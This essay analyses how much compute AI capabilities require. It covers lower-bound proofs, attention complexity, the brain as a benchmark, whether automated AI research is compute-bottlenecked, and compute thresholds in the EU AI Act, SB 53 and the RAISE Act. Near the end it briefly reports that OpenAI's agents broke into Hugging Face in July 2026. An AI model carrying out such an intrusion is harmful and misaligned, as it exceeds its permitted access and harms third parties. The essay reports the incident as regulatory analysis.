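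The last row ends at an amount of compute that 100 H100 chips could perform in about nine and a half months. A group with the budget for that many chips could meet the requirement sooner than the table suggests, because the same budget buys more compute each year. Byrnes cites an Epoch AI estimate that operations per dollar grow by about 30% a year. If the requirement also falls threefold each year, the gap between the requirement and what the group can afford shrinks by a factor of 3.9 a year, and the wait drops from 4.2 years to 3.4.

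The fastest rates can't continue for long. If the requirement fell 60-fold a year, 10^26 FLOP would shrink to about 1.3 × 10^17 in five years, and a single H100 could train a model at 174 in about five minutes. If it fell 10-fold a year, the same training would take a month, which is still hard to believe. A factor of 60 may describe the first year after a capability appears, when later developers remove the waste from the first run and learn from its model. Extending that rate much further assumes that developers will always have as much waste left to remove.

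## Proving that less cannot suffice

However fast a compute requirement falls, it can't fall below the least compute that any possible method could use. Past trends and failed searches for methods that use less can't establish that minimum, so showing that an amount is required in the strongest sense takes a mathematical proof.

Some problems provably require enormous amounts of computation. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed in 1965 that for practically any amount of computing time, some problem needs that much. One example is predicting whether an arbitrary program will stop within 10^26 steps, which no general method can do much faster than running the program. But that problem is hard by design, and for more natural problems the best general lower bounds barely exceed the work of reading the input. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that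 an unreleased OpenAI model proved the first bound of this kind that grows faster than the input, for the problem of telling whether all $n$ items in a list are different. The bound is $n$ times a power of $\log n$, and $\log n$ is about 30 for a billion items.

### How many facts a model can store

A parameter stored in $b$ bits can take $2^b$ values, so a model with $N$ parameters has at most $2^{bN}$ possible settings. A collection of random facts containing $K$ bits of information could have turned out in $2^K$ ways, and a model that recalls it perfectly needs a different setting for each. Therefore

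$$bN \ge K$$

This is a theorem. It holds for every architecture and every way of training, provided the model can't look anything up.

The theorem limits the total number of bits, but a single parameter can in principle hold many. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) proves upper and lower bounds showing that the number of parameters a transformer needs to memorize one answer per text grows only with the square root of the number of texts. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about 32,000 parameters could memorize yes-or-no answers for a billion texts, but each parameter would need about 32,000 bits.

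Real parameters have 8 or 16 bits, but trained models use only part of that space. For *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented facts and found that they stored about 2 bits per parameter, even when each parameter had only 8 bits. They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. For *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues used random data, which has no patterns for a model to exploit. They measured about 3.6 bits per parameter in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. A similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

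Suppose a capability involves recalling a billion facts, each with 50 bits of unpredictable information, enough to pick one item out of 10^15. The facts then contain 5 × 10^10 bits in total.

| Basis | Kind of result | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting argument, 16-bit parameters | Theorem | At most 16 | At least 3.1 billion |
| Counting argument, 8-bit parameters | Theorem | At most 8 | At least 6.3 billion |
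| Morris and colleagues | Measurement | 3.6 | 14 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Measurement | 2 | 25 billion |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Measurement | 0.8 | 63 billion |

The measurements describe particular recipes, and they already differ by a factor of more than four. A new recipe could require less than any of them, though never less than the minimum set by the theorem.

To estimate training compute from the parameter count, suppose each fact takes 20 tokens to state and appears 100 times in the training data. One billion facts then take up 2 × 10^12 tokens, and with 25 billion parameters the $6ND$ formula gives 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Both the model and the data grow in proportion to the number of facts, so compute grows with the square of that number. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 18 billion facts.

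The theorem bounds memory, so almost none of this compute follows from it. A program could copy the billion facts into a database with about 5 × 10^10 operations, one per bit. The remaining factor of several trillion comes from assuming that the model learns facts by reading them repeatedly.

Nobody knows how many bits a model needs to reach an ECI of 174, and facts about the real world are partly predictable from one another. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate, extrapolated from experiments, that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The counting argument applies only to facts drawn at random, so it can't establish a minimum for a specific text such as Wikipedia. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that no consistent set of axioms can establish that a particular text beyond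 a fairly small length has no shorter description.

### Problems that need written-out steps

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on all positions at once, so the number of sequential steps doesn't grow with the length of the input. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal used this in 2023 to prove that a single pass can only solve problems in a class called TC0, which is roughly the set of problems that can be solved in a fixed number of parallel steps.

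Tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles is probably outside that class. Each shuffle acts on the result of the previous one, and nobody knows how to compress a long chain of them into a fixed number of parallel steps. Nobody has proved it impossible, either, so this limit on transformers depends on an assumption that most specialists believe.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit, since the model can read back what it wrote and continue from there. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can track the cups if it can write roughly one step per shuffle. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows the same way.

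Researchers later studied how many steps a model has to write. Alireza Amiri and colleagues proved in 2025 that a simplified transformer, whose attention picks out a single position at a time, needs roughly $n$ written steps to tell whether a string of $n$ binary digits has an odd number of ones. Their theorem relies on no unproved assumption, but it doesn't extend to transformers with ordinary attention. David Chiang and Peter Cholak had already constructed one that solves the same problem in one pass.

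These results concern inference compute and model design, and don't give a lower bound on training compute. They also apply to inputs of unlimited length. In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer could track the cups in a single pass if its depth grew with the logarithm of the number of shuffles. For a million shuffles that logarithm is about 20, so a few dozen layers might be enough. A model that can run code could write a short program to track the cups.

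### How many examples learning needs

Suppose a model has to learn a table of $K$ random yes-or-no answers from examples drawn at random. It gets every answer it has seen right and half of the others, so to be right 90% of the time it must have seen 80% of the table. After $m$ examples it has seen a share of about $1 - e^{-m/K}$, which gives

$$m = K\ln 5 \approx 1.6K$$

With a billion entries, no learner of any kind can do it with much less than 1.6 billion examples.

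A general version of this result covers learners that choose from a set of candidate rules. The bound depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension $d$, the largest number of cases to which the candidate rules can assign every possible combination of answers. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in 1989 that reaching an error rate of $\varepsilon$ can take a number of examples proportional to $d/\varepsilon$. Their proof uses the hardest rule in the set and the hardest mix of cases, so easier problems may need fewer examples. Mathematics and program code have far more structure than a random table, and nobody has proved such a bound for them.

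Other proofs cover only some ways of learning. In one task, each input is a string of 100 binary digits, and its label records whether a hidden subset of the digits contains an odd number of ones. Avrim Blum and colleagues proved in 1994 that a learner given only approximate averages over many examples needs exponentially many such averages, around 10 billion for this task. Ordinary neural-network training works a lot like this, since each adjustment averages over a batch. But a learner that treats the labels as a system of equations can find the subset from little more than 100 examples, with about a million operations.

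### Attention and the refuted hypothesis

The best-known lower bounds for transformers concern attention. The standard method compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) proved that no method is substantially faster for every input, unless a well-known hypothesis about logic problems is false.

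They used a puzzle called Orthogonal Vectors. Given two lists of $n$ strings of zeros and ones, is there a pair, one from each list, with no position where both have a one? Checking every pair takes about $n^2$ comparisons. Duman Keles and colleagues first turned this into the question of whether some pair has at least $t$ ones in common. They then fed the strings $a_i$ and $b_j$ to a simple form of attention, which outputs

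$$Y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{C\,a_i\cdot b_j}$$

where $a_i \cdot b_j$ is the number of ones in common. If no pair reaches $t$, every output is at most $n e^{C(t-1)}$. If some pair does, at least one output is $e^{Ct}$ or more. With $C = 2\ln n$ the second number is $n$ times the first, so a glance at the $n$ outputs settles the question. Anyone who could compute attention in time $n^{1.9}$ could therefore solve Orthogonal Vectors almost as fast.

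Josh Alman and Zhao Song sharpened the result in 2023. They found that the time needed to approximate attention very accurately depends on the size of the numbers entering the attention step. Below about $\sqrt{\log n}$, the approximation takes barely more than linear time, but around that size it takes quadratic time under the same hypothesis. In September 2026, *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* extended this to rough approximations.

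The hypothesis was the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). It concerns $k$-SAT, the problem of finding values for $n$ true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions with $k$ variables each. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. According to SETH, no method can cut the exponent by the same percentage for every $k$. Earlier work had shown that a fast method for Orthogonal Vectors would violate SETH, so a fast method for attention would violate it too.

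In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted SETH, together with the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its algorithm solves $k$-SAT for every fixed $k$ in a time of about

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

An internal Claude model found another refutation, which Anthropic published as *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The exponent in the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than $n$, so it eventually falls below any fixed percentage of $n$.

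Neither refutation makes any practical computation faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Lower bounds of this type have equally little bearing on practice. A proof that attention takes roughly quadratic time as $n$ goes to infinity would still allow a method a thousand times faster on every text anyone will ever write.

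Earlier in the month that SETH was refuted, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two other standard hypotheses, one about finding three numbers that sum to zero and one about shortest paths in networks. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why people believed these two hypotheses. The reasons were that many people had looked for faster algorithms without success, and that Gasarch thought there were none. A conditional lower bound therefore depends on a failed search, as does an informal claim that nobody can train a certain model with less compute.

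### What still supports the attention bounds

The derivation from Orthogonal Vectors to attention is still correct. It never depended on SETH, which was only a reason to think Orthogonal Vectors is hard. A fast method for $k$-SAT does not provide one for Orthogonal Vectors, because the known conversion only turns fast methods for Orthogonal Vectors into fast methods for $k$-SAT. Huang and Chen (2026) state the lower bound for attention directly under the hypothesis that Orthogonal Vectors takes roughly quadratic time, in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*.

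That hypothesis is still open. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes that the best known algorithm is only slightly faster than checking every pair. Chukhin also proved the hypothesis, without unproven assumptions, for circuits with a fixed number of layers and strings somewhat longer than $\log n$. The proof does not apply to real computers, because they can carry out long chains of steps.

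The hypothesis has lost a second source of support. *More Consequences of Falsifying SETH and the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture* (Abboud, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) had linked a version with longer strings to the difficulty of finding hypercliques, which are tightly connected groups in a generalized kind of network. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) gave a faster algorithm for finding them, and Fischer credits AI with nearly all of it.

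Researchers are looking for replacement assumptions. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) recovers the quadratic bound for Orthogonal Vectors from a new assumption about a special family of logic formulas, but researchers have had little time to test it. In October, *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) recovered many lost bounds in geometry from a hypothesis about evenly spaced numbers, and Fischer refuted that hypothesis too in November.

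Orthogonal Vectors is still plausibly hard. People have presumably tried the same AI systems on it, since it is an obvious next target, and no fast algorithm has appeared. But that is only a few weeks of evidence, and people's decades of failure to find one are weaker evidence than they were in September.

Even a proof would barely affect the running example. The bounds hold only if the model's comparison vectors get longer as the text does. For vectors of fixed length $d$, Huang and Chen found an algorithm whose time grows as $n$ to the power $2 - 2/(\lfloor d/2\rfloor + 1)$, up to smaller factors. With $d = 4$ the exponent is 4/3. With $d = 128$, a common choice, it is 1.97, which for a million tokens saves at most a factor of 1.5, and the smaller factors cancel that saving. More importantly, the $6ND$ formula can usually leave out the work done by attention, and a model could reach 174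 with an approximation of attention that works on ordinary text, or with no attention at all.

### The human brain as an existence proof

If a system achieves a capability with little compute, no true lower bound for that capability can exceed the amount it used. For capabilities that no model has yet, people often use the human brain as the example.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on forecasting transformative AI gives the usual estimate of how much computation a human brain performs by adulthood. A brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and 32 years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person is a fully trained adult after about 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the amount in the running example.

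The figure for the brain is a rough conversion. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 study for the funder Open Philanthropy starts from 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, each of which receives 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If imitating the effect of a signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain's total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. The lifetime total is 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, and the top of that range is at least as high as the amount in the running example. Nobody knows which details of a synapse matter, so the true figure could be outside the range.

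The human brain is evidence about how much compute it takes to learn a job. Epoch AI's trial with real tasks showed that this is a different capability from having an ECI of 174. No person has an ECI that high, because no human has the breadth of knowledge to match Fable 5.2 across 41 benchmarks.

Learning to use language fluently doesn't require trillions of words of text. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, about 1/150,000 of the number of tokens used to train DeepSeek-V3, though children also learn by seeing, touching and experimenting.

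The main objection is that a newborn's brain, unlike an untrained network, has a structure, a way of learning and instincts that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Cotra estimated that all animal nervous systems together performed about 10^41 FLOP over that time, and gave the lifetime estimate only 5% of the weight in her forecast.

The counting argument for storage limits how much evolution could have passed on. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each storing two bits, for a total of 750 megabytes. Even at one bit per synapse, that is enough to specify less than a ten-thousandth of the connections in a brain, so most of what an adult knows must come from learning. But finding 750 megabytes of good design could still take an enormous amount of computation. The genome may spare the learner most of the search, as the digits supplied in advance do in Sunehag's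 secret-string example.

If a claim about required compute covers every possible method, even one that starts with a design as good as the genome's, then the brain sets an upper limit of about 10^24 FLOP for learning a human job, give or take a factor of a hundred. The brain sets no limit on a claim that covers only methods known today, because nobody knows how to build a brain.

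## Judging whether AI research itself needs more compute

Researchers can reduce the compute a capability requires by finding better methods, but finding them takes compute too. Many people conclude that AI progress cannot speed up much without more compute, because finding better methods takes large experiments. If so, AI systems that take over AI research will soon be limited by the number of experiments they can run. Otherwise, each improvement could speed up the next without any new chips or data centers, which Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) calls a software intelligence explosion.

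### Stating the claim exactly

The sentence leaves open how much is "much", which compute it means, and what "more" is relative to. One way to fill in the blanks is:

> As of December 2026, no research method, with or without AI researchers, lets a leading developer double the rate at which it gains ECI points without growing its research compute faster than before.

Research compute here means the compute for experiments plus the inference compute for AI systems that do research. The inference compute has to be included because a developer that adds such systems is using compute to get more research labor.

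The claim is easier to defend if it assumes the developer's compute stays fixed, and that version matters most for a software intelligence explosion. A company that doubled its pace while its compute kept growing at the old rate would refute the version above but not the fixed-compute version.

### The compute behind past innovations

The claim assumes that better methods take large experiments, which is partly a historical question. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute for every model the researchers had trained for the original paper.

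| Innovation | Year | Compute for the published experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Chinchilla scaling law | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP |

About half of the 36 techniques took no more compute to develop than training GPT-2 did. Nine took almost none, mostly because they were faster ways of computing the same result, which researchers can check without training a whole model. The published experiments for all 36 add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of what DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took.

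The amounts of compute rose steeply over time, which weakens this evidence against the claim. A limit of 10^22 FLOP per innovation would have ruled out one of the ten innovations from before 2020 and seven of the eight from 2024. Excluding innovations that took almost no compute, Barnett found that the amount grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, which would bring the median to about 10^24 FLOP by 2028. Newer ideas may need larger tests, or researchers may have run larger tests only because they had more chips.

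Barnett also found that about half of the innovations would have been possible on eight H100s. This result covers older work, because none of the eight innovations from 2024 has a hardware figure. Some methods for splitting a model across chips used few operations but a lot of hardware, in one case the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

The totals leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, the earlier research behind each idea, post-training, and whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret. Barnett therefore treats them as a lower bound on the compute researchers used. The research may have required less than these totals, because researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to conserve compute.

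Counting innovations also gives each one equal weight, although Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the long-run efficiency gain to two of them, the transformer and Chinchilla's corrected balance of model size and data. The transformer experiments would take about 28 hours on one H100 running at 40% efficiency. The Chinchilla experiments took about 2,600 times as much compute.

### How far labor can replace compute

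Researchers might make up for running fewer experiments by thinking harder about each one. Economists measure this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs raises its ratio of compute to labor by $\sigma$ percent. Compute and labor are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

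Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for research output $F$ from compute $K$ and labor $L$:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight of compute. At $\sigma = 1$ the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$. If the two inputs start at 1 with equal weights, and compute stays fixed, extra labor multiplies output by these factors:

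| $\sigma$ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | Unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from 27 company-years of data on wages, staff, chip prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

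They then tried a version that assumes researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, so it replaces the amount of compute with the number of such experiments a company could run. The estimate of $\sigma$ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

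An invented example shows how the same purchases can give opposite answers, depending on whether we count compute or full-size experiments. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company uses 400 times as much of it per employee. Counting compute, $\sigma$ is 2.6, since $10^{2.6} \approx 400$. Now suppose the largest models have also grown 400-fold. Each employee can run only as many full-size experiments as before, and each experiment costs 40 times as much relative to wages. The company has not replaced any experiments with labor despite the higher price, so $\sigma$ is 0 when we count experiments.

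The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of full-size experiments stayed constant, but that number is the main input in the second version. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

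The first estimate is also uncertain. It drops from 2.58 to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices, which makes compute and labor mild complements, although Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar under other choices. Companies also bought more compute because larger models worked better, which can look like substitution in a regression on prices.

### How tight the bottleneck might be

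Ege Erdil and others at Epoch AI have argued that compute is a tight bottleneck on AI research. Research staff and compute grew together for a decade, so past progress is no evidence that adding staff alone would have sustained it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that automated research could run short of compute for experiments, for running the AI researchers, or for training the next model.

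Some methods help only at scale, such as the corrected balance of model size and data. AI researchers with small experiment budgets could easily dismiss them, which strengthens the case that AI research needs more compute.

Davidson grants that such methods count against a software intelligence explosion but thinks the effect is small. A company that compares models over many years may credit better methods with gains that came from larger runs, and those gains would stop if compute stopped growing. But Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months. Compute grows little in that time, so most of the measured gain would continue even if compute stopped growing. This is a good reply about the measured rate of progress, but it doesn't explain how researchers would find such methods without large runs.

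Better researchers can also get more out of each experiment. If an AI researcher could predict the result of a full-size run from a run a thousandth the size, it could test a thousand ideas with the compute that one idea takes now. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a fixed ability to extrapolate from small runs doesn't change the outcome, but an ability that keeps improving would ease the bottleneck.

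Even if compute and labor are complements, research may still speed up a lot with compute as the bottleneck. In the formula above, with $\sigma = 0.5$, unlimited labor doubles output if compute's weight is 0.5 and raises it tenfold if the weight is 0.1. Someone who claims that progress "cannot speed up much" therefore has to estimate the weight as well as the elasticity.

Simulations don't settle whether AI research needs more compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found a software intelligence explosion in 49% of simulated cases, but it leaves out bottlenecks in experiment and training compute. The 49% therefore applies only if those bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion.

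### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were near 1.3 or 3.

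Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI's help with research causes about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

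In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, estimated how much extra labor such a speed-up implies. Cotra starts from the fact that training compute also drives progress. If methods and compute each contributed half of past progress, and compute's contribution stays the same, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If methods contributed two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

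Cotra uses a speed-up factor of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its cause. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments have equal weight and that $\sigma$ is 1. Output then grows with the square root of labor, so the speed-up takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. Cotra raises the guess to about 10 because ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

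This calculation assumes an answer to the disputed question. At a $\sigma$ of 2.58, improving methods 2.5 to 3 times as fast would take 4.5 to 5.8 times the labor. At a $\sigma$ of 0.5, with equal weights, it would be impossible without more experiments, because extra labor can at most double output. If Anthropic improved its methods that fast while its experiment compute grew no faster than before, the bottleneck can't be that tight.

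The public evidence doesn't establish that condition. METR's finding about training compute is evidence against the view that progress can speed up only if training runs grow faster. But the claim is about research compute, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this too. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so its researchers and their AI agents probably had much more compute than a year earlier.

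### Other explanations for the speed-up

Anthropic may have sped up for a more ordinary reason, which is that it moved to large-scale reinforcement learning late, as nostalgebraist suspects. OpenAI sped up similarly in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the reinforcement learning explanation some support. On three of four measures, progress had sped up, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

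If nostalgebraist is right, METR gives AI too much credit, but the compute claim is hardly stronger, because Anthropic would still have sped up without faster growth in training compute. However, such a switch can happen only once, and Anthropic may have learned the main idea from OpenAI's success without running the experiments that led to it.

Part of the change may be a single jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits well. Mythos models are larger than the earlier Opus models, so extra training compute could explain some of the jump. METR is confident that compute growth did not cause the speed-up, which counts against this explanation, but outsiders can't check METR's reasons.

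The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and including other developers' models lowers the main estimate to 1.4. The drop could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than theirs. A speed-up of 1.4 would be less than the doubling that the claim rules out.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Either their models underestimate how easily AI research can be sped up, or METR's estimate is too high.

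### A more direct test

A developer could test whether AI research needs more compute by giving similar research teams the same AI tools but randomly assigned compute budgets. After six months, the developer would measure the compute-equivalent gain of each team's best methods in a few large runs, because some methods help only at scale. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to estimate $\sigma$.

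The cuts in compute would have to be large to distinguish between values of $\sigma$. With equal weights, a team with a quarter of the usual compute should produce 58% of the usual output if $\sigma$ is 2.58 and 50% if it is 1. Luck could easily hide that difference. With a hundredth of the compute, the team should produce 35% if $\sigma$ is 2.58, 10% if it is 1, and 2% if it is 0.5.

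## Using the claim in laws and international limits

Lawmakers have to choose a number long before anyone runs such a trial. The number is usually a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Some rules only require closer scrutiny of models above the threshold, while others would ban training them. How much evidence a threshold needs depends on which kind of rule it triggers and on what happens to models below it.

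### The argument for exempting small models

Suppose a government worries about a dangerous capability $D$, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. It exempts every model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP from its safety rules, on these grounds:

1. $D$ requires at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute.
2. This model took less than 10^26 FLOP.
3. Therefore this model lacks $D$.

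The argument is valid, so its conclusion can be false only if one of the premises is false. The second premise depends on the counting rules, which can put the same model above or below the threshold. The first premise is a very broad requirement claim. Because the law covers every developer, the claim must hold for every method that any of them knows or will discover before lawmakers next revise the law. It must also hold for distillation from existing models and for whatever users later do to a model with tools, fine-tuning or extra inference compute.

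A government also worries about more than one danger. If the dangerous capabilities are $D_1, \dots, D_n$, the exemption is safe only if the line is at or below the smallest of their requirements:

$$C_{\text{line}} \le \min_i C^*(D_i)$$

A compute threshold meant to cover every dangerous capability has to be set by the one that takes the least compute, and a specialized model may reach that capability with very little. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI partly accounted for this. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

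Even if $D$ requires 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 10^27 FLOP might not have it. A requirement claim could justify exempting models below that threshold, but restricting models above it takes some further reason to think they are dangerous.

Nobody has shown that any dangerous capability requires 10^26 FLOP in this broad sense. Laws with compute thresholds would be hard to justify if they depended on such a proof.

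### A threshold as a first filter

In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made a case for compute thresholds that doesn't need the first premise. They argued that training compute is the best available measure for picking out models that deserve closer study, because it tends to rise with capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can roughly check it. They thought the closer study, rather than the amount of compute, should determine which precautions a developer has to take.

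Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that an ideal agreement might let countries approve each dangerous project based on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. They thought AI safety was too poorly understood for that, so they similarly used a pretraining compute threshold as a stand-in.

A filter only needs dangerous models to be more common above the line than below it. Take an invented year in which developers release 200 models, ten of them dangerous:

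| Line | Models above it | Dangerous models above it | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 40 | 9 | 1 |

Lowering the threshold adds 28 reviews and finds four more dangerous models. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a review and the harm a missed model could do. Deciding this doesn't require proof that any capability needs 10^25 FLOP. The lower threshold still misses one dangerous model, so the law needs another way to cover it.

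Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, objected in 2024 that even the correlation is too loose and changes too fast. Hooker pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones, and to gains from better data, fine-tuning and inference compute that a count of training FLOP doesn't reflect. If governments use compute at all, Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts as the field changes, such as a percentile of recent models, combined with other measures of risk.

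Events since then have mostly supported Hooker. By Epoch AI's estimates, Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which nearly matched the far stronger GPT-5, took 9.7 × 10^24. A line at 10^25 would pick out the wrong one of the two. (The estimate for DeepSeek's model is much too rough to say which side of the line it is really on, which is a problem in itself.)

I still think Heim and Koessler are right that a compute threshold is useful as a first filter. Most models take far less than 10^25 FLOP to train and are far from the frontier, and a regulator with a small staff needs a quick way to set them aside. Hooker's examples are a strong objection to a law that treats every model below the threshold as safe, but a weaker one to a law that uses the threshold to decide which models to examine first.

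### The thresholds now in law

| Law | Line | Main duties above it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement by the Commission since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish safety information and report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
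| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Similar to SB 53 | Signed in December 2025 and later amended, takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The EU's compute threshold comes closest to a filter. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and poses "systemic risk". A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if other evidence, such as its abilities or number of users, suggests that it belongs in the same class.

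SB 53 has no such route for models below its compute threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is not a "frontier model" under the law, however dangerous it is. California's legislators may have wanted to spare smaller companies the paperwork, so the exclusion doesn't show that they believed such models were harmless. The law also spares smaller companies by reserving its heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The amended RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure.

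### The 2026 dispute over 10^25

Anthropic backed SB 53 and its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but since June 2026 it has wanted a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who disclosed that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, said the company had always regarded 10^26 as a starting point, IT之家 reports. He argued that a threshold of 10^26 can miss very capable models. As an example, he cited the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said the break-in had escaped regulation because the rules relied on that threshold alone.

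If McCandlish is right about the case, a model below 10^26 FLOP took part in a real attack on another company. That would be a serious miss for the filter and an even bigger problem for the argument for exemption.

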